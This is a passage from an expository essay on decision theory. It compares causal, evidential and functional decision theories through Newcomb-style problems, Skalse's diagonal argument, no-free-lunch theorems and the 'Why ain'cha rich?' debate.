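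Δ differs from the predictor's accuracy. Suppose everyone over fifty follows EDT, everyone younger follows CDT, and the groups are equally large. A predictor who goes only by age is right every time. The EDT followers one-box and get $1,000,000 each, while the CDT followers two-box and get $1,000 each. But a campaign that converted everyone to one theory would not change anyone's age, so half the opaque boxes would be full whichever theory it promoted. The average would be $501,000 under CDT and $500,000 under EDT. CDT therefore wins on Sjölander's measure, although its followers each got $999,000 less than EDT's before the campaign.

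Sjölander also considers theories that have the agent take two boxes with some probability p. If q(p) is the resulting chance that the predictor forecasts two-boxing, the average payoff is xp + z(1 − q(p)), and he finds that the best p may lie where the slope of q equals x/z. For example, if q(p) = p², the best p is 0.0005, which earns 25 cents more on average than always taking one box. The slope condition gives the best p only if q gets steeper as p rises. If q flattens out, that point gives the lowest average, and the best theory has the agent always take one box or always take two.

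### Payoffs that respond to a policy

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that chooses a policy directly. One of their tests is a small version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box always holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor forecasts one-boxing.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
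|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $10 | $0 |
| Take two boxes | $11 | $1 |

The agent's policy is a probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α reads the policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability

p(2α − 1) + 0.5(2 − 2α).

A perfect predictor (α = 1) thus forecasts one-boxing as often as the agent one-boxes, and a useless one (α = 0.5) forecasts it half the time regardless of what the agent does. Multiplying the probability of a one-boxing forecast by $10 and adding 1 − p dollars for the transparent box gives an average payoff of 11 − 10α + (20α − 11)p dollars. This payoff rises with p if α is above 0.55 and falls if α is below 0.55.

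| Accuracy α | Always one box | Always two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| 0.55 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 0.75 | $7.50 | $3.50 |
| 1 | $10.00 | $1.00 |

This agrees with Sjölander's threshold. Switching from always taking one box to always taking two raises the chance of a two-box forecast by 2α − 1. Here x/z is 1/10, so one-boxing wins if 2α − 1 is above 0.1.

The agent consistently chose the best policy in simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes. Aryal and colleagues had given it the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it only had to compare candidate values of p. Its success mainly distinguishes it from CDT. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that EDT also takes one box, though they think for the wrong reason.

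In problems like this, two agents with the same policy get the same average payoff, so no rival outperforms an agent that finds the best policy. In DP(XDT), however, the chooser's policy can differ from the policy that determines what is in the box. If the box-filler applied the threshold rule to this agent, the agent would still average at least $500 less than a rival.

### Averages depend on the weights

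One can also keep every problem, give each a weight, such as the probability of meeting it, and rank theories by their average payoff. Yudkowsky and Soares use a simple form of this method when they ask who earns the most across Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem combined.

If CDT and EDT are the only candidates, which one does better on average depends on how often each problem comes up. EDT is $979,000 ahead in Newcomb's problem with a 99 percent predictor, and CDT is $1,000 ahead in the smoking lesion problem. EDT therefore has the higher average unless people face the lesion problem more than 979 times as often as Newcomb's problem. Multiplying a problem's stakes by ten has the same effect on the comparison as making the problem ten times as common.

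The ranking is less secure if the set includes problems that reward agents for what they would do in other problems. Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem with probability w. Otherwise she meets a mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if no such gift were at stake. If the predictor is perfect, a one-boxer averages $1,000,000 × w, while a two-boxer averages $1,000 × w + $1,000,000 × (1 − w).

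| Weight w on Newcomb's problem | One-boxer's average | Two-boxer's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $250,000 | $750,250 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $500,500 |
| 0.75 | $750,000 | $250,750 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxing does better only if w exceeds 1000/1999, or about 0.50025. If the gift is only $1,000, one-boxing does better whenever w exceeds 0.001.

A problem designed around a theory can show that the theory is beatable yet have little effect on its average payoff. Suppose XDT permits exactly one box in DP(XDT), and its followers have a chance e of meeting that problem. On average, they get e × $1,000 less than a rival who acts differently only in that problem. If e is one in a million, the loss is a tenth of a cent.

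In the series of patched theories T0, T1, T2 and so on, each theory after the first corrects the mistake that the previous one makes in its own problem. If DP(T0) has a weight of 1/2, DP(T1) a weight of 1/4, and so on, T10 averages only 98 cents less than the most anyone could earn in these problems. It takes the better box in the first ten and falls $1,000 short in each of the others, which have a total weight of 1/1024. T11 has a higher average, but only by 49 cents. If the stakes doubled from each problem to the next, however, they would offset the shrinking weights, and every later problem would add as much to T10's average loss as the one before.

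### The no-free-lunch theorems

A well-known result in computer science also shows that every method loses somewhere. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that an algorithm that does unusually well on one class of problems does worse on another, which offsets the gain. The problems are search tasks, in which an algorithm looks for the highest or lowest value of an unknown function by examining one point after another. Their earlier report, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, states that all such algorithms perform the same when averaged over all possible functions.

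The smallest example has two points, a and b, each with a value of 0 or 1, so there are four possible functions. One algorithm examines a, another examines b, and each may examine only one point.

| Value at a, value at b | Algorithm that examines a finds | Algorithm that examines b finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each algorithm finds the value 1 in two of the four cases. With more points, an algorithm could use the values it has already found to choose the next point to check, but it would gain nothing on average, because among all the functions that agree with those values, each unchecked point is 0 as often as it is 1.

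In both the theorems and Skalse's argument, a method that wins in some problems loses in others. But an algorithm in the table loses because it doesn't know the function, and the function doesn't depend on the algorithm. In DP(XDT), the agent knows the rule for filling the box, and XDT loses because that rule depends on XDT's verdict. Skalse also doesn't need an average, since one losing problem is enough for his conclusion.

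The theorems also imply that no search algorithm dominates another over the set of all functions, because a dominant algorithm would have a higher average. In decision theory, however, every definite theory has a patched rival that dominates it if payoffs depend only on what the agent does in the problem at hand.

Decision theories also receive a description of the problem, which usually includes information about the payoffs. "Alphabetical decision theory", which ignores this information and picks the act whose name comes first in the alphabet, shows how much difference it makes. In the umbrella example, the theory picks "leave" over "take", for an expected utility of 4. If we rename "take" to "carry umbrella", it takes the umbrella and gets 5. Its average over the two versions is 4.5, while maximising expected utility gets 5 in both.

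Even for search algorithms, the equality holds only under strict conditions. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain that all algorithms have the same average over a finite set of functions if and only if the functions are equally likely and the set is *closed under permutation*, which means that rearranging which points have which values always produces another function in the set. The four functions above meet this condition, but a set that contains (0, 1) without (1, 0) does not. Igel and Toussaint argue that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form a set that is closed under permutation, and they extend the theorem to functions that are not equally likely.

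### Where could the weights come from?

The obvious way to weight problems in an average is by how often they occur. An engineer designing an agent for a particular job could estimate how often it will face forecasts, threats or lotteries. For a theory meant to guide everyone, the weights depend on how often each problem will arise in the future, so people who disagree about what will happen will also disagree about which theory has the highest average.

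*When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) notes that the weights can instead express how much someone cares about each problem. Earlier writers had assumed that a problem either mattered or didn't. The paper also rejects an argument that equal averages are improbable because almost no distribution over problems would produce them. That argument wrongly assumes that someone picks the distribution at random from all possible ones.

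Another proposal is to weight every problem equally when there is no reason to favour any. According to *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), Wolpert defended equal weights by pointing out that as many prior distributions favour algorithm A over algorithm B as favour B over A. The paper accepts that a critic who proposes unequal weights has to justify them, but answers that equal weights are also a distribution and need justifying too. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert later put more emphasis on what the theorems imply without equal weights. They show, for example, that choosing the algorithm with the worst record on test data works as well as choosing the one with the best, unless one assumes something about how the candidates are related to the problems they will face. A philosopher who prefers the theory that earned most in familiar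 examples needs a similar assumption about unfamiliar ones.

Another option is to give simpler problems more weight in the average. Legg–Hutter intelligence scores a policy by its average value across a class of environments, weighted by a prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that a policy has the highest score exactly when it maximises this weighted average, so there is a best achievable score for any given prior. But Leike and Hutter show that when the prior favours environments with short programs, the score depends on the choice of programming language, and they call the measure entirely subjective.

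Difficulties like these lead Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) to argue, in *Winning isn't enough*, that "good performance" offers little guidance by itself, and that people also need principles they can't justify by performance, such as indifference between possibilities or a preference for simple hypotheses. Their argument applies directly to averages over decision problems, because we can't use an average to rank theories until we have chosen the weights on some other basis.

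### Should contrived problems count?

Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss alphabetical decision theory partly because it gives bad answers in "most other dilemmas". There are infinitely many possible dilemmas, so "most" depends on a judgment about which ones count for more. The judgment seems right here, because a predictor who rewards alphabetical choices is far less likely than an ordinary decision where the order of the names is irrelevant. But giving contrived problems no weight would also exclude Newcomb's problem as philosophers usually state it.

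Contrived problems can have some weight without deciding the result if their effects cancel. Suppose a mind reader who pays two-boxers $1,000,000 and one who pays one-boxers the same sum are equally likely. The two gifts then add the same amount to everyone's average, and with a perfect predictor one-boxing is ahead by w × $999,000, however small w is. The gifts don't cancel if there is a reason to expect one more than the other. For instance, people reward those who keep promises more often than those who break them, so a defender can't use symmetry to dismiss every problem in which agents are rewarded for what they do elsewhere.

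DP(XDT) raises a different difficulty because its probability may depend on how many people follow XDT, just as burglars read a guide to hiding jewellery only if it is popular. If a policy-maker got everyone to follow d, exploiters would target d. The theory would then affect payoffs through other people's behaviour, which breaks Sjölander's assumption of no direct effect. But if exploiters set up DP(d) equally often whichever theory d everyone followed, a policy-maker choosing among theories that take the open box in their own problems could ignore these cases, since each theory would get the same $1,000.

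One can also judge each option by its worst case, which requires no weights. Aryal and colleagues' agent does this when it has no basis for assigning probabilities. In one experiment, it chose between two arms of a gambling machine. One arm paid 1 unit with probability 0.7, and the other paid 1 unit with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the arm that paid more often also had some chance of losing 1,000 units. The researchers measured each agent's regret, which is how far its expected payoff fell short of what the best policy would earn for someone who knew which world they were in.

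| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Worst-case agent | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian agent, expecting 99% risky | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian agent, expecting 1% risky | 609.6 |
| 1% | Worst-case agent | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian agent, expecting 1% risky | 0.4 |

The Bayesian figures cover only agents that always took the act with the highest expected payoff. The worst-case agent did as well as a well-informed Bayesian agent in mostly risky worlds and far better than a misinformed one. In mostly safe worlds, its caution lowered its payoff by about 39 units.

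The worst-case rule works here because the researchers allowed only two kinds of world, but it can't rank decision theories over all possible problems. For any theory, there is a possible problem in which a mind reader pays that theory's followers nothing, no matter what they do. So if no problem takes money away, every theory has the same worst case, which is getting nothing.

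## Does earning less show that a theory is irrational?

A gambler who stakes her house on one number at roulette may win, but winning wouldn't make the bet sensible. Similarly, a theory's followers may earn less than others without choosing badly. Anyone who argues that earning less shows a theory is irrational therefore needs a premise connecting earnings to rationality. Philosophers have disputed that premise since the 1970s, mostly in discussions of Newcomb's problem.

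### The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument

One-boxers used to taunt two-boxers by asking, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) quotes a careful version of this argument by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. With its last steps spelled out, it runs as follows.

1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers earn more on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone who faces the problem can see that this is true.
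3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT tells people to take the option that foreseeably does worse.
5. It is irrational to take an option that foreseeably does worse.
6. So CDT gives irrational advice in Newcomb's problem.

Both sides accept the first two premises. With a 99 percent accurate predictor, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000, and a two-boxer can work this out before she chooses. The two sides disagree about what "does better" means and whether premise 5 is true.

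One defence of premise 5 is that a rational choice maximises expected return. Wells answers that this begs the question, because EDT is the view that one should choose the option with the highest expected return, given that one takes it. He thinks the argument is stronger as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer, and the best explanation is supposed to be that they choose rationally and two-boxers don't.

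Causal decision theorists offer another explanation. Lewis replies that two-boxers are poor because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He takes the point from Gibbard and Harper, who wrote in 1978 that if a good predictor richly rewards people she expects to be irrational, irrational people will get rich. Lewis says the predictor *pre-rewards* them, since the money is in place before they choose and their choice doesn't cause it to be there. Skalse cites James Joyce's 1999 book for a similar reply, that one-boxers have better options than two-boxers but choose irrationally among them.

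Wells supports the reply with a case called Bluecomb. The boxes are as in Newcomb's problem, but an observer puts the million in the opaque box if the agent has blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both. The one-boxers end up far richer only because of their eye colour, and each of them gained nothing by leaving the other $1,000 behind. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor scans brains for some property E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. He argues that E explains the one-boxers' wealth just as eye colour does in Bluecomb.

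A defender of EDT can accept everything Wells says about Bluecomb. The agent there knows the colour of her eyes, so her choice gives her no evidence about the box, and EDT tells her to take both. The same goes for Schwarz's example of someone who notices that first-class passengers are rich and buys a first-class ticket, because she already knows her bank balance. In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know whether she has E, and her choice is strong evidence about it. EDT's defender therefore has a principled reason to discount the riches of blue-eyed one-boxers but not those of one-boxers in Newcomb's problem.

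A causal decision theorist will say that the agent's ignorance of E does not change what is in the box. Each side is then relying on its own view of what a choice makes a difference to, which is what they disagreed about at the start. Schwarz concludes that arguments of this kind always beg the question.

Another objection to the causal reply comes from the philosophy of free will. In a *Frankfurt case*, someone stands ready to force an agent to do something if she shows signs of doing otherwise, but never has to step in because she does it on her own. Philosophers who use these cases typically claim that she had no opportunity to do otherwise. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* argues that anyone who grants this can't also defend two-boxers by saying that they had no opportunity to get more than $1,000.

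### Can a predictor reward what EDT forbids?

Lewis regretfully called the dispute a standoff. He had hoped to persuade one-boxers that a predictor could make irrational people rich under any account of rationality. They would then have had to agree that being rich doesn't show that someone is rational. But he found that nobody can knowingly reward choices that EDT counts as irrational.

To see why, suppose the predictor instead leaves the million only if he expects the agent to make the choice that EDT forbids. He is nearly always right, and the agent knows his policy. There are three possibilities.

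- EDT forbids taking one box. The agent then expects the million if she takes one box and not if she takes both, so EDT requires her to take one.
- EDT forbids taking both boxes. She then expects the million only if she takes both, so EDT requires her to take both.
- EDT forbids neither. The predictor then never leaves the million, so taking both boxes is $1,000 better and EDT forbids taking one.

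Each possibility contradicts itself, so the predictor can't carry out the policy. Someone can still get rich by making a choice that violates EDT, but only unexpectedly.

Lewis's conclusion survives an apparent counterexample, Skalse's DP(EDT), in which the closed box holds $2,000 only if EDT forbids taking it. The box-filler doesn't need to predict what the chooser will do, because he responds to what EDT permits its followers to do. A follower of EDT would regard taking the closed box as evidence that it was empty, so if she took it by mistake, the $2,000 would surprise her. A rival who has worked out EDT's verdict expects the $2,000, but given those beliefs, the closed box has the higher conditional expected value, so EDT would recommend it too. So nobody in DP(EDT) both expects the larger sum and gets it by doing what EDT would forbid someone with her beliefs to do.

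### Cases in which followers of EDT earn less

Several writers have tried to turn the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against EDT. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) dismisses the argument, and Wells and Schwarz both discuss the baseball bets Arntzenius used against it. In those bets, a perfect predictor announces whether the agent will win, and followers of CDT seem to earn more. *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"* (Ahmed and Price 2011) objects that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages over the wrong population of acts.

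Wells also thinks the example fails, partly because a follower of CDT who can predict her own choices won't always bet on the Yankees. Suppose the predictor tells her that her bet will lose. If she is confident that she will bet on the Yankees, she must be confident that the Yankees will lose, and CDT then recommends the Red Sox. CDT recommends the Yankees only if she gives them more than a two-thirds chance of winning. After the announcement, she can do that only if she thinks there is less than a one-third chance that she will bet on them.

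Wells's own case avoids this difficulty. He adds a predictor and a light to his coin toss for a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice, in which the agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. The predictor forecasts whether she will buy it and sets the light by these rules:

- If the box holds the check and the forecast is "free", the light is on.
- If the box holds the invoice and the forecast is "buy", the light is off.
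- Otherwise, a coin toss decides whether the light is on.

She can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. The next table gives the expected value EDT assigns to each act after she looks, assuming a perfect predictor.

| | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

If the light is on and she buys the box, for example, the forecast must have been "buy", and the box must hold the check, because an invoice with that forecast would have turned the light off. Under EDT, she should therefore buy the box whatever she sees. She can foresee this before looking, and she knows that buyers lose $2,000 on average. So she pays the $2,000 fee, takes the box for free without looking at the light, and loses only $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains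 $1,000 on average. A fair coin determines what is in the box, so both have the same chance of getting the check.

Arntzenius gives a more general diagnosis. He proposes that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions, and he argues that EDT breaks a version of this maxim. In his small Newcomb's problem, one box holds $1 and the other may hold $10. If the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, then under EDT taking only the second box is worth $9 and taking both is worth $2. But an agent who follows EDT knows that if she saw the contents before her choice took effect, she would prefer to have taken both, whatever she saw. An agent who follows CDT prefers both boxes before and after seeing the contents, so she foresees no such change of mind. An EDT follower might even pay to avoid the information. Wells calculates that in the usual Newcomb's problem,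 with a predictor of the same accuracy, she would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking into the opaque box.

A defender of EDT might blame these losses on the agent's inability to commit. If she could bind herself in advance to take Wells's box for free, she would, and she would earn as much as a follower of CDT. Wells replies that followers of CDT can't bind themselves either and still do better, so the inability can't explain the difference in earnings.

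Weatherson reports another reply that Ahmed made in 2020. When the two agents decide whether to pay the fee, one knows she will later follow EDT and the other knows she will later follow CDT, so the comparison is between agents with different evidence about what comes next. Weatherson answers that this reply would also defend CDT in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers and two-boxers also have different beliefs.

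### A number that neither theory uses

Weatherson offers a case designed to avoid Ahmed's complaint. The chooser sees how a fair coin landed and announces "Up" or "Down". A predictor has foreseen what she would announce for each result but hasn't seen the coin, and now guesses how it landed. The chooser's payoffs are as follows.

| | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
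| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory recommends "Up". After tails, the payoff depends on the plan the predictor foresaw. If she foresaw "Up" for both results, she learns nothing about the coin from an announcement of "Up" and guesses at random. She also guesses at random if the announcement surprises her. If she foresaw "Up" after heads and "Down" after tails, the announcement seems to reveal how the coin landed.

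| After tails | Predictor foresaw "Up" | Predictor foresaw "Down" |
|---|---|---|
| Say "Up" | 34 | 40 |
| Say "Down" | 22 | 44 |

Followers of EDT assume that the forecast matches their choice, compare 34 with 44, and choose "Down". They therefore reveal the coin every time, getting 40 after heads and 44 after tails, for an average of 42.

Weatherson compares EDT with a version of CDT that Gallow defends, which evaluates each choice by how much more it yields than the alternative would have. Saying "Up" yields 12 more if the predictor foresaw "Up", while saying "Down" yields only 4 more if she foresaw "Down". So Gallow's theory recommends "Up" whether the coin lands heads or tails. Its followers never reveal how the coin landed, and they average (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

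The two theories give different advice only after tails, but the payoff of 400 that puts Gallow's theory ahead is available only after heads. If that payoff were less than 60, followers of EDT would have the higher average, yet neither theory's advice would change. Weatherson concludes that the argument from riches shows which theory a person would have done best to adopt at the outset, not which choice is best when she has to make it. He adds that defenders of EDT can't coherently use the argument, because they judge choices only by what may follow from them.

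For almost any two theories, he says, there are cases in which each does better than the other. Skalse's argument makes this a problem for premise 5. Applied to theories, the premise would make a theory irrational if its followers foreseeably earn less than another theory's followers in some problem. If every theory has a losing case, every theory would then be irrational. A defender of the argument against CDT needs a narrower premise, under which CDT is irrational because of Newcomb's problem but her own theory isn't irrational because of some other problem.

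### Earning less and giving money away

Oesterheld and Conitzer, citing Skalse, say that no theory can realistically achieve the highest payoff under all circumstances. They instead ask whether a theory ever leads people to *volunteer* to lose money when they could walk away with no loss, a test that not every theory fails.

They find that CDT fails this test. In their Adversarial Offer, a buyer who follows CDT pays $1 for a box and loses 25 cents on average, though he could have bought nothing. They then add an earlier step, in which the seller offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday if he can, and expects to lose 25 cents, so under CDT he should pay the 20 cents. He is then certain to lose money, while someone who refused both offers would lose nothing.

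This resembles Wells's case against EDT, in which the agent also pays to avoid a choice that her own theory would later recommend. Each side can therefore object that the other's theory leads agents to pay to avoid their own later choices.

DP(XDT) doesn't show that a theory fails this test. Followers of EDT and FDT take the open box and get $1,000, and even someone who picks an empty closed box has paid nothing. Charging for the boxes wouldn't change this in general, because someone who follows a theory that rules out paying never chooses to lose money. The diagonal argument shows that the follower of any definite theory misses a larger sum, but it doesn't show that anyone can take money from her. It also gives nobody a motive to set up the problem, since Skalse's box-filler gives money away, unlike the seller in the Adversarial Offer, who makes a profit.

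### Which replies still work in DP(XDT)?

The causal reply fails in DP(XDT), where everyone faces the same boxes, and a more refined version is even worse for a defender of XDT. Chloe, the two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue, argues that rational people are good at creating wealth and need not be good at ending up with it. She compares a one-boxer to an heir who wastes part of an inherited fortune. By her measure, two-boxing creates $1,000 and one-boxing destroys $1,000, whatever is in the opaque box. If XDT forbids taking the closed box, a follower of XDT takes $1,000 from the open box when she could have had $2,000, so she destroys $1,000. A follower of YDT takes the closed box and creates $1,000.

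XDT fares better under Chloe's full rule. She doesn't blame people for waste they can't avoid, so she compares the expected waste of each option, supposing the agent takes it. A follower of XDT may reason, as a follower of EDT would, that if she takes the closed box, it must be empty, and she will have wasted $1,000 by not taking the open one. Since either choice wastes $1,000, she isn't to blame for either under Chloe's rule.

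However, the rule can lead a player to earn less. In another of Gallow's games, one envelope holds $20, and the other holds $100 if a 90 percent predictor expected the player to take the $20. Someone who takes the $20 expects to waste $70, because the other envelope probably holds the $100. Someone who takes the other envelope expects to waste only $10. Chloe therefore takes the other envelope and averages $10, half of what anyone who always takes the $20 gets, and her opponent finds this silly.

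Another reply compares a follower of XDT to someone who wisely refuses to buy a lottery ticket that turns out to win. If a ticket costs $2 and has a one-in-a-million chance of winning $1 million, it is worth $1 on average, so buying it is a bad bet even if it wins. Likewise, taking the closed box might be a bad bet that happens to pay.

Skalse thinks the lottery comparison fits poorly. A ticket buyer doesn't know the winning number and can't work it out. In DP(XDT), the agent knows how the box-filler used XDT, and what XDT permits can be calculated, so her information logically entails what is in the closed box.

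But people don't always know what their information entails. Arithmetic determines whether the billionth digit of pi is even, but someone who has no time to compute it may still reasonably treat a bet on it as roughly fifty-fifty. An agent who can't work out XDT's verdict has a similar excuse. The two people who have never heard of decision theory, for example, both give the closed box a 30 percent chance of being full. The one who takes it and finds $2,000 really has made a bad bet that paid off, and the other can fairly say that she chose better and earned less.

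Followers of EDT and FDT who know which theory they follow can't use this excuse. They can work out in a few steps that their theory forbids taking the closed box, and therefore that the closed box holds $2,000. If they are right to take the open box, it must be for some other reason.

### Can XDT and YDT both be right?

Skalse also considers the defence that XDT gives the right verdict even though followers of YDT get $2,000. If XDT permits only the open box, its followers get $1,000. If it permitted the closed box, a follower who took it would get nothing.

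Skalse finds this plausible but notices the odd consequence that what is rational seems to depend on which theory a person follows. Nobody would want to say that a follower of YDT is wrong to take the closed box, since she knows it holds $2,000 and gets it. So the open box is right for one agent and the closed box for the other, though both have the same boxes and the same information. Skalse doesn't see how to spell this out, and suspects that it amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems.

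Some of the oddity comes from using "right" in several senses. It can describe the act that brings more money, the act that is rational given what the agent believes, or the theory it would be best to have. The table shows which is which in DP(EDT), where EDT permits only the open box, for agents who know which theory they follow and have worked out what EDT permits.

| Question | Follower of EDT | Follower of CDT |
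|---|---|---|
| Which act brings more money? | Closed | Closed |
| Which act is rational by EDT's standard? | Open | Closed |
| Which act is rational by CDT's standard? | Closed | Closed |
| Which act is rational by FDT's standard? | Open | Closed |
| Which theory is best to have here? | One that takes the closed box | One that takes the closed box |

Skalse defends XDT by answering a question the table doesn't cover, which is what verdict a theory should give in its own problem. The answer is "open", because the box-filler adapts to whatever the theory permits. Someone writing the theory would care about this, just as someone writing a guide to hiding jewellery would care about burglars who read it. The closed box can still bring more money to everyone who actually chooses, because by then the box-filler has finished adapting. So XDT's verdict and YDT's choice can both be right if "right"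 means something different in each case.

The rows about rationality are harder, and the theories handle the oddity differently. By EDT's standard, the two agents should act differently because only one of them thinks that taking the closed box would mean it was empty. This is no stranger than telling one walker to take an umbrella and another to leave it at home when only the first expects rain. Skalse's suspicion is correct here, because under the epistemic standard two agents face the same problem only if these beliefs match.

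By CDT's standard, both agents should take the closed box because both know it is full. This removes the oddity, but it also defeats the defence of EDT, because it means EDT's follower is making a mistake. A defender of CDT can't use this answer for her own theory. In DP(CDT), each verdict CDT might give undermines the belief that supported it, so the corresponding row has no settled entry for a follower of CDT.

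By FDT's standard, the two agents differ because the contents of the closed box depend on the output of the EDT follower's decision procedure but not on that of the CDT follower's. Rationality here depends on how the agent decides, which Skalse found hard to explain. A defender of FDT already accepts that dependence when she says that a forecast in Newcomb's problem would vary with the agent's procedure. For anyone who doesn't accept it, the result is still odd even after the questions are separated.

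It also leaves a conflict with an appealing principle. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* states the principle behind the simplest argument for two-boxing: nobody should choose an act if she knows that it would make her worse off than some identifiable alternative. Suppose XDT permits exactly one box in its own problem and its follower works out which. She then knows that the other box holds $1,000 more, so she breaks the principle by following XDT. Defenders of EDT and FDT have already rejected the principle, since one-boxers knowingly leave $1,000 behind. Defenders of CDT rely on it, so they have to say either that CDT's followers can't finish working out its verdict in DP(CDT) or that no choice there is rational.

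### Judging theories by principles

If winnings can't settle which theory is rational, one could try judging theories by whether they satisfy attractive principles, but those can conflict too. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no theory of a very common kind gives two verdicts that causal decision theorists find compelling. These theories value an act by the average value of what may happen on the supposition that the agent performs it, and they include EDT and most versions of CDT. In both of Elga's cases, the agent thinks that certain deterministic laws, D, are probably true, and she can raise her hand or not. In the first case, raising it is a way of endorsing D and not raising it is a way of denying D, and she cares only about being right, so she should raise it. In the second, she wants it to be true that the state of the world in 1900, together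 with D, entails that she raises her hand. Call this proposition H. She also slightly prefers not to raise her hand, and since she can't influence the past, causal reasoning tells her not to. Let P_R and P_N be her probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand and that she doesn't. Then

P_R(D) ≤ P_R(H) ≤ P_N(H) ≤ P_N(not D).

The first step holds because if D is true and she raises her hand, the past and the laws must have entailed that she would. The causal verdict in the second case requires the middle step, however much she cares about H compared with her hand. The last step holds because if she doesn't raise her hand, H and D can't both be true. Together, the steps imply that endorsing D is no better a bet than denying it, which contradicts the verdict in the first case. The proof assumes that both cases are possible, that both involve genuine decisions, and that the theory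 uses the same method of supposing an act in each. Defenders of EDT avoid the contradiction by rejecting the second verdict. Others give up the shared method of supposing, or argue that the agent isn't really making a decision in one of the cases. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, proposes a new theory meant to handle both Newcomb's problem and cases like these, which Ahmed devised to support EDT. Elga, a causal decision theorist, finds each of the conflicting assumptions attractive and doesn't say which one to abandon.
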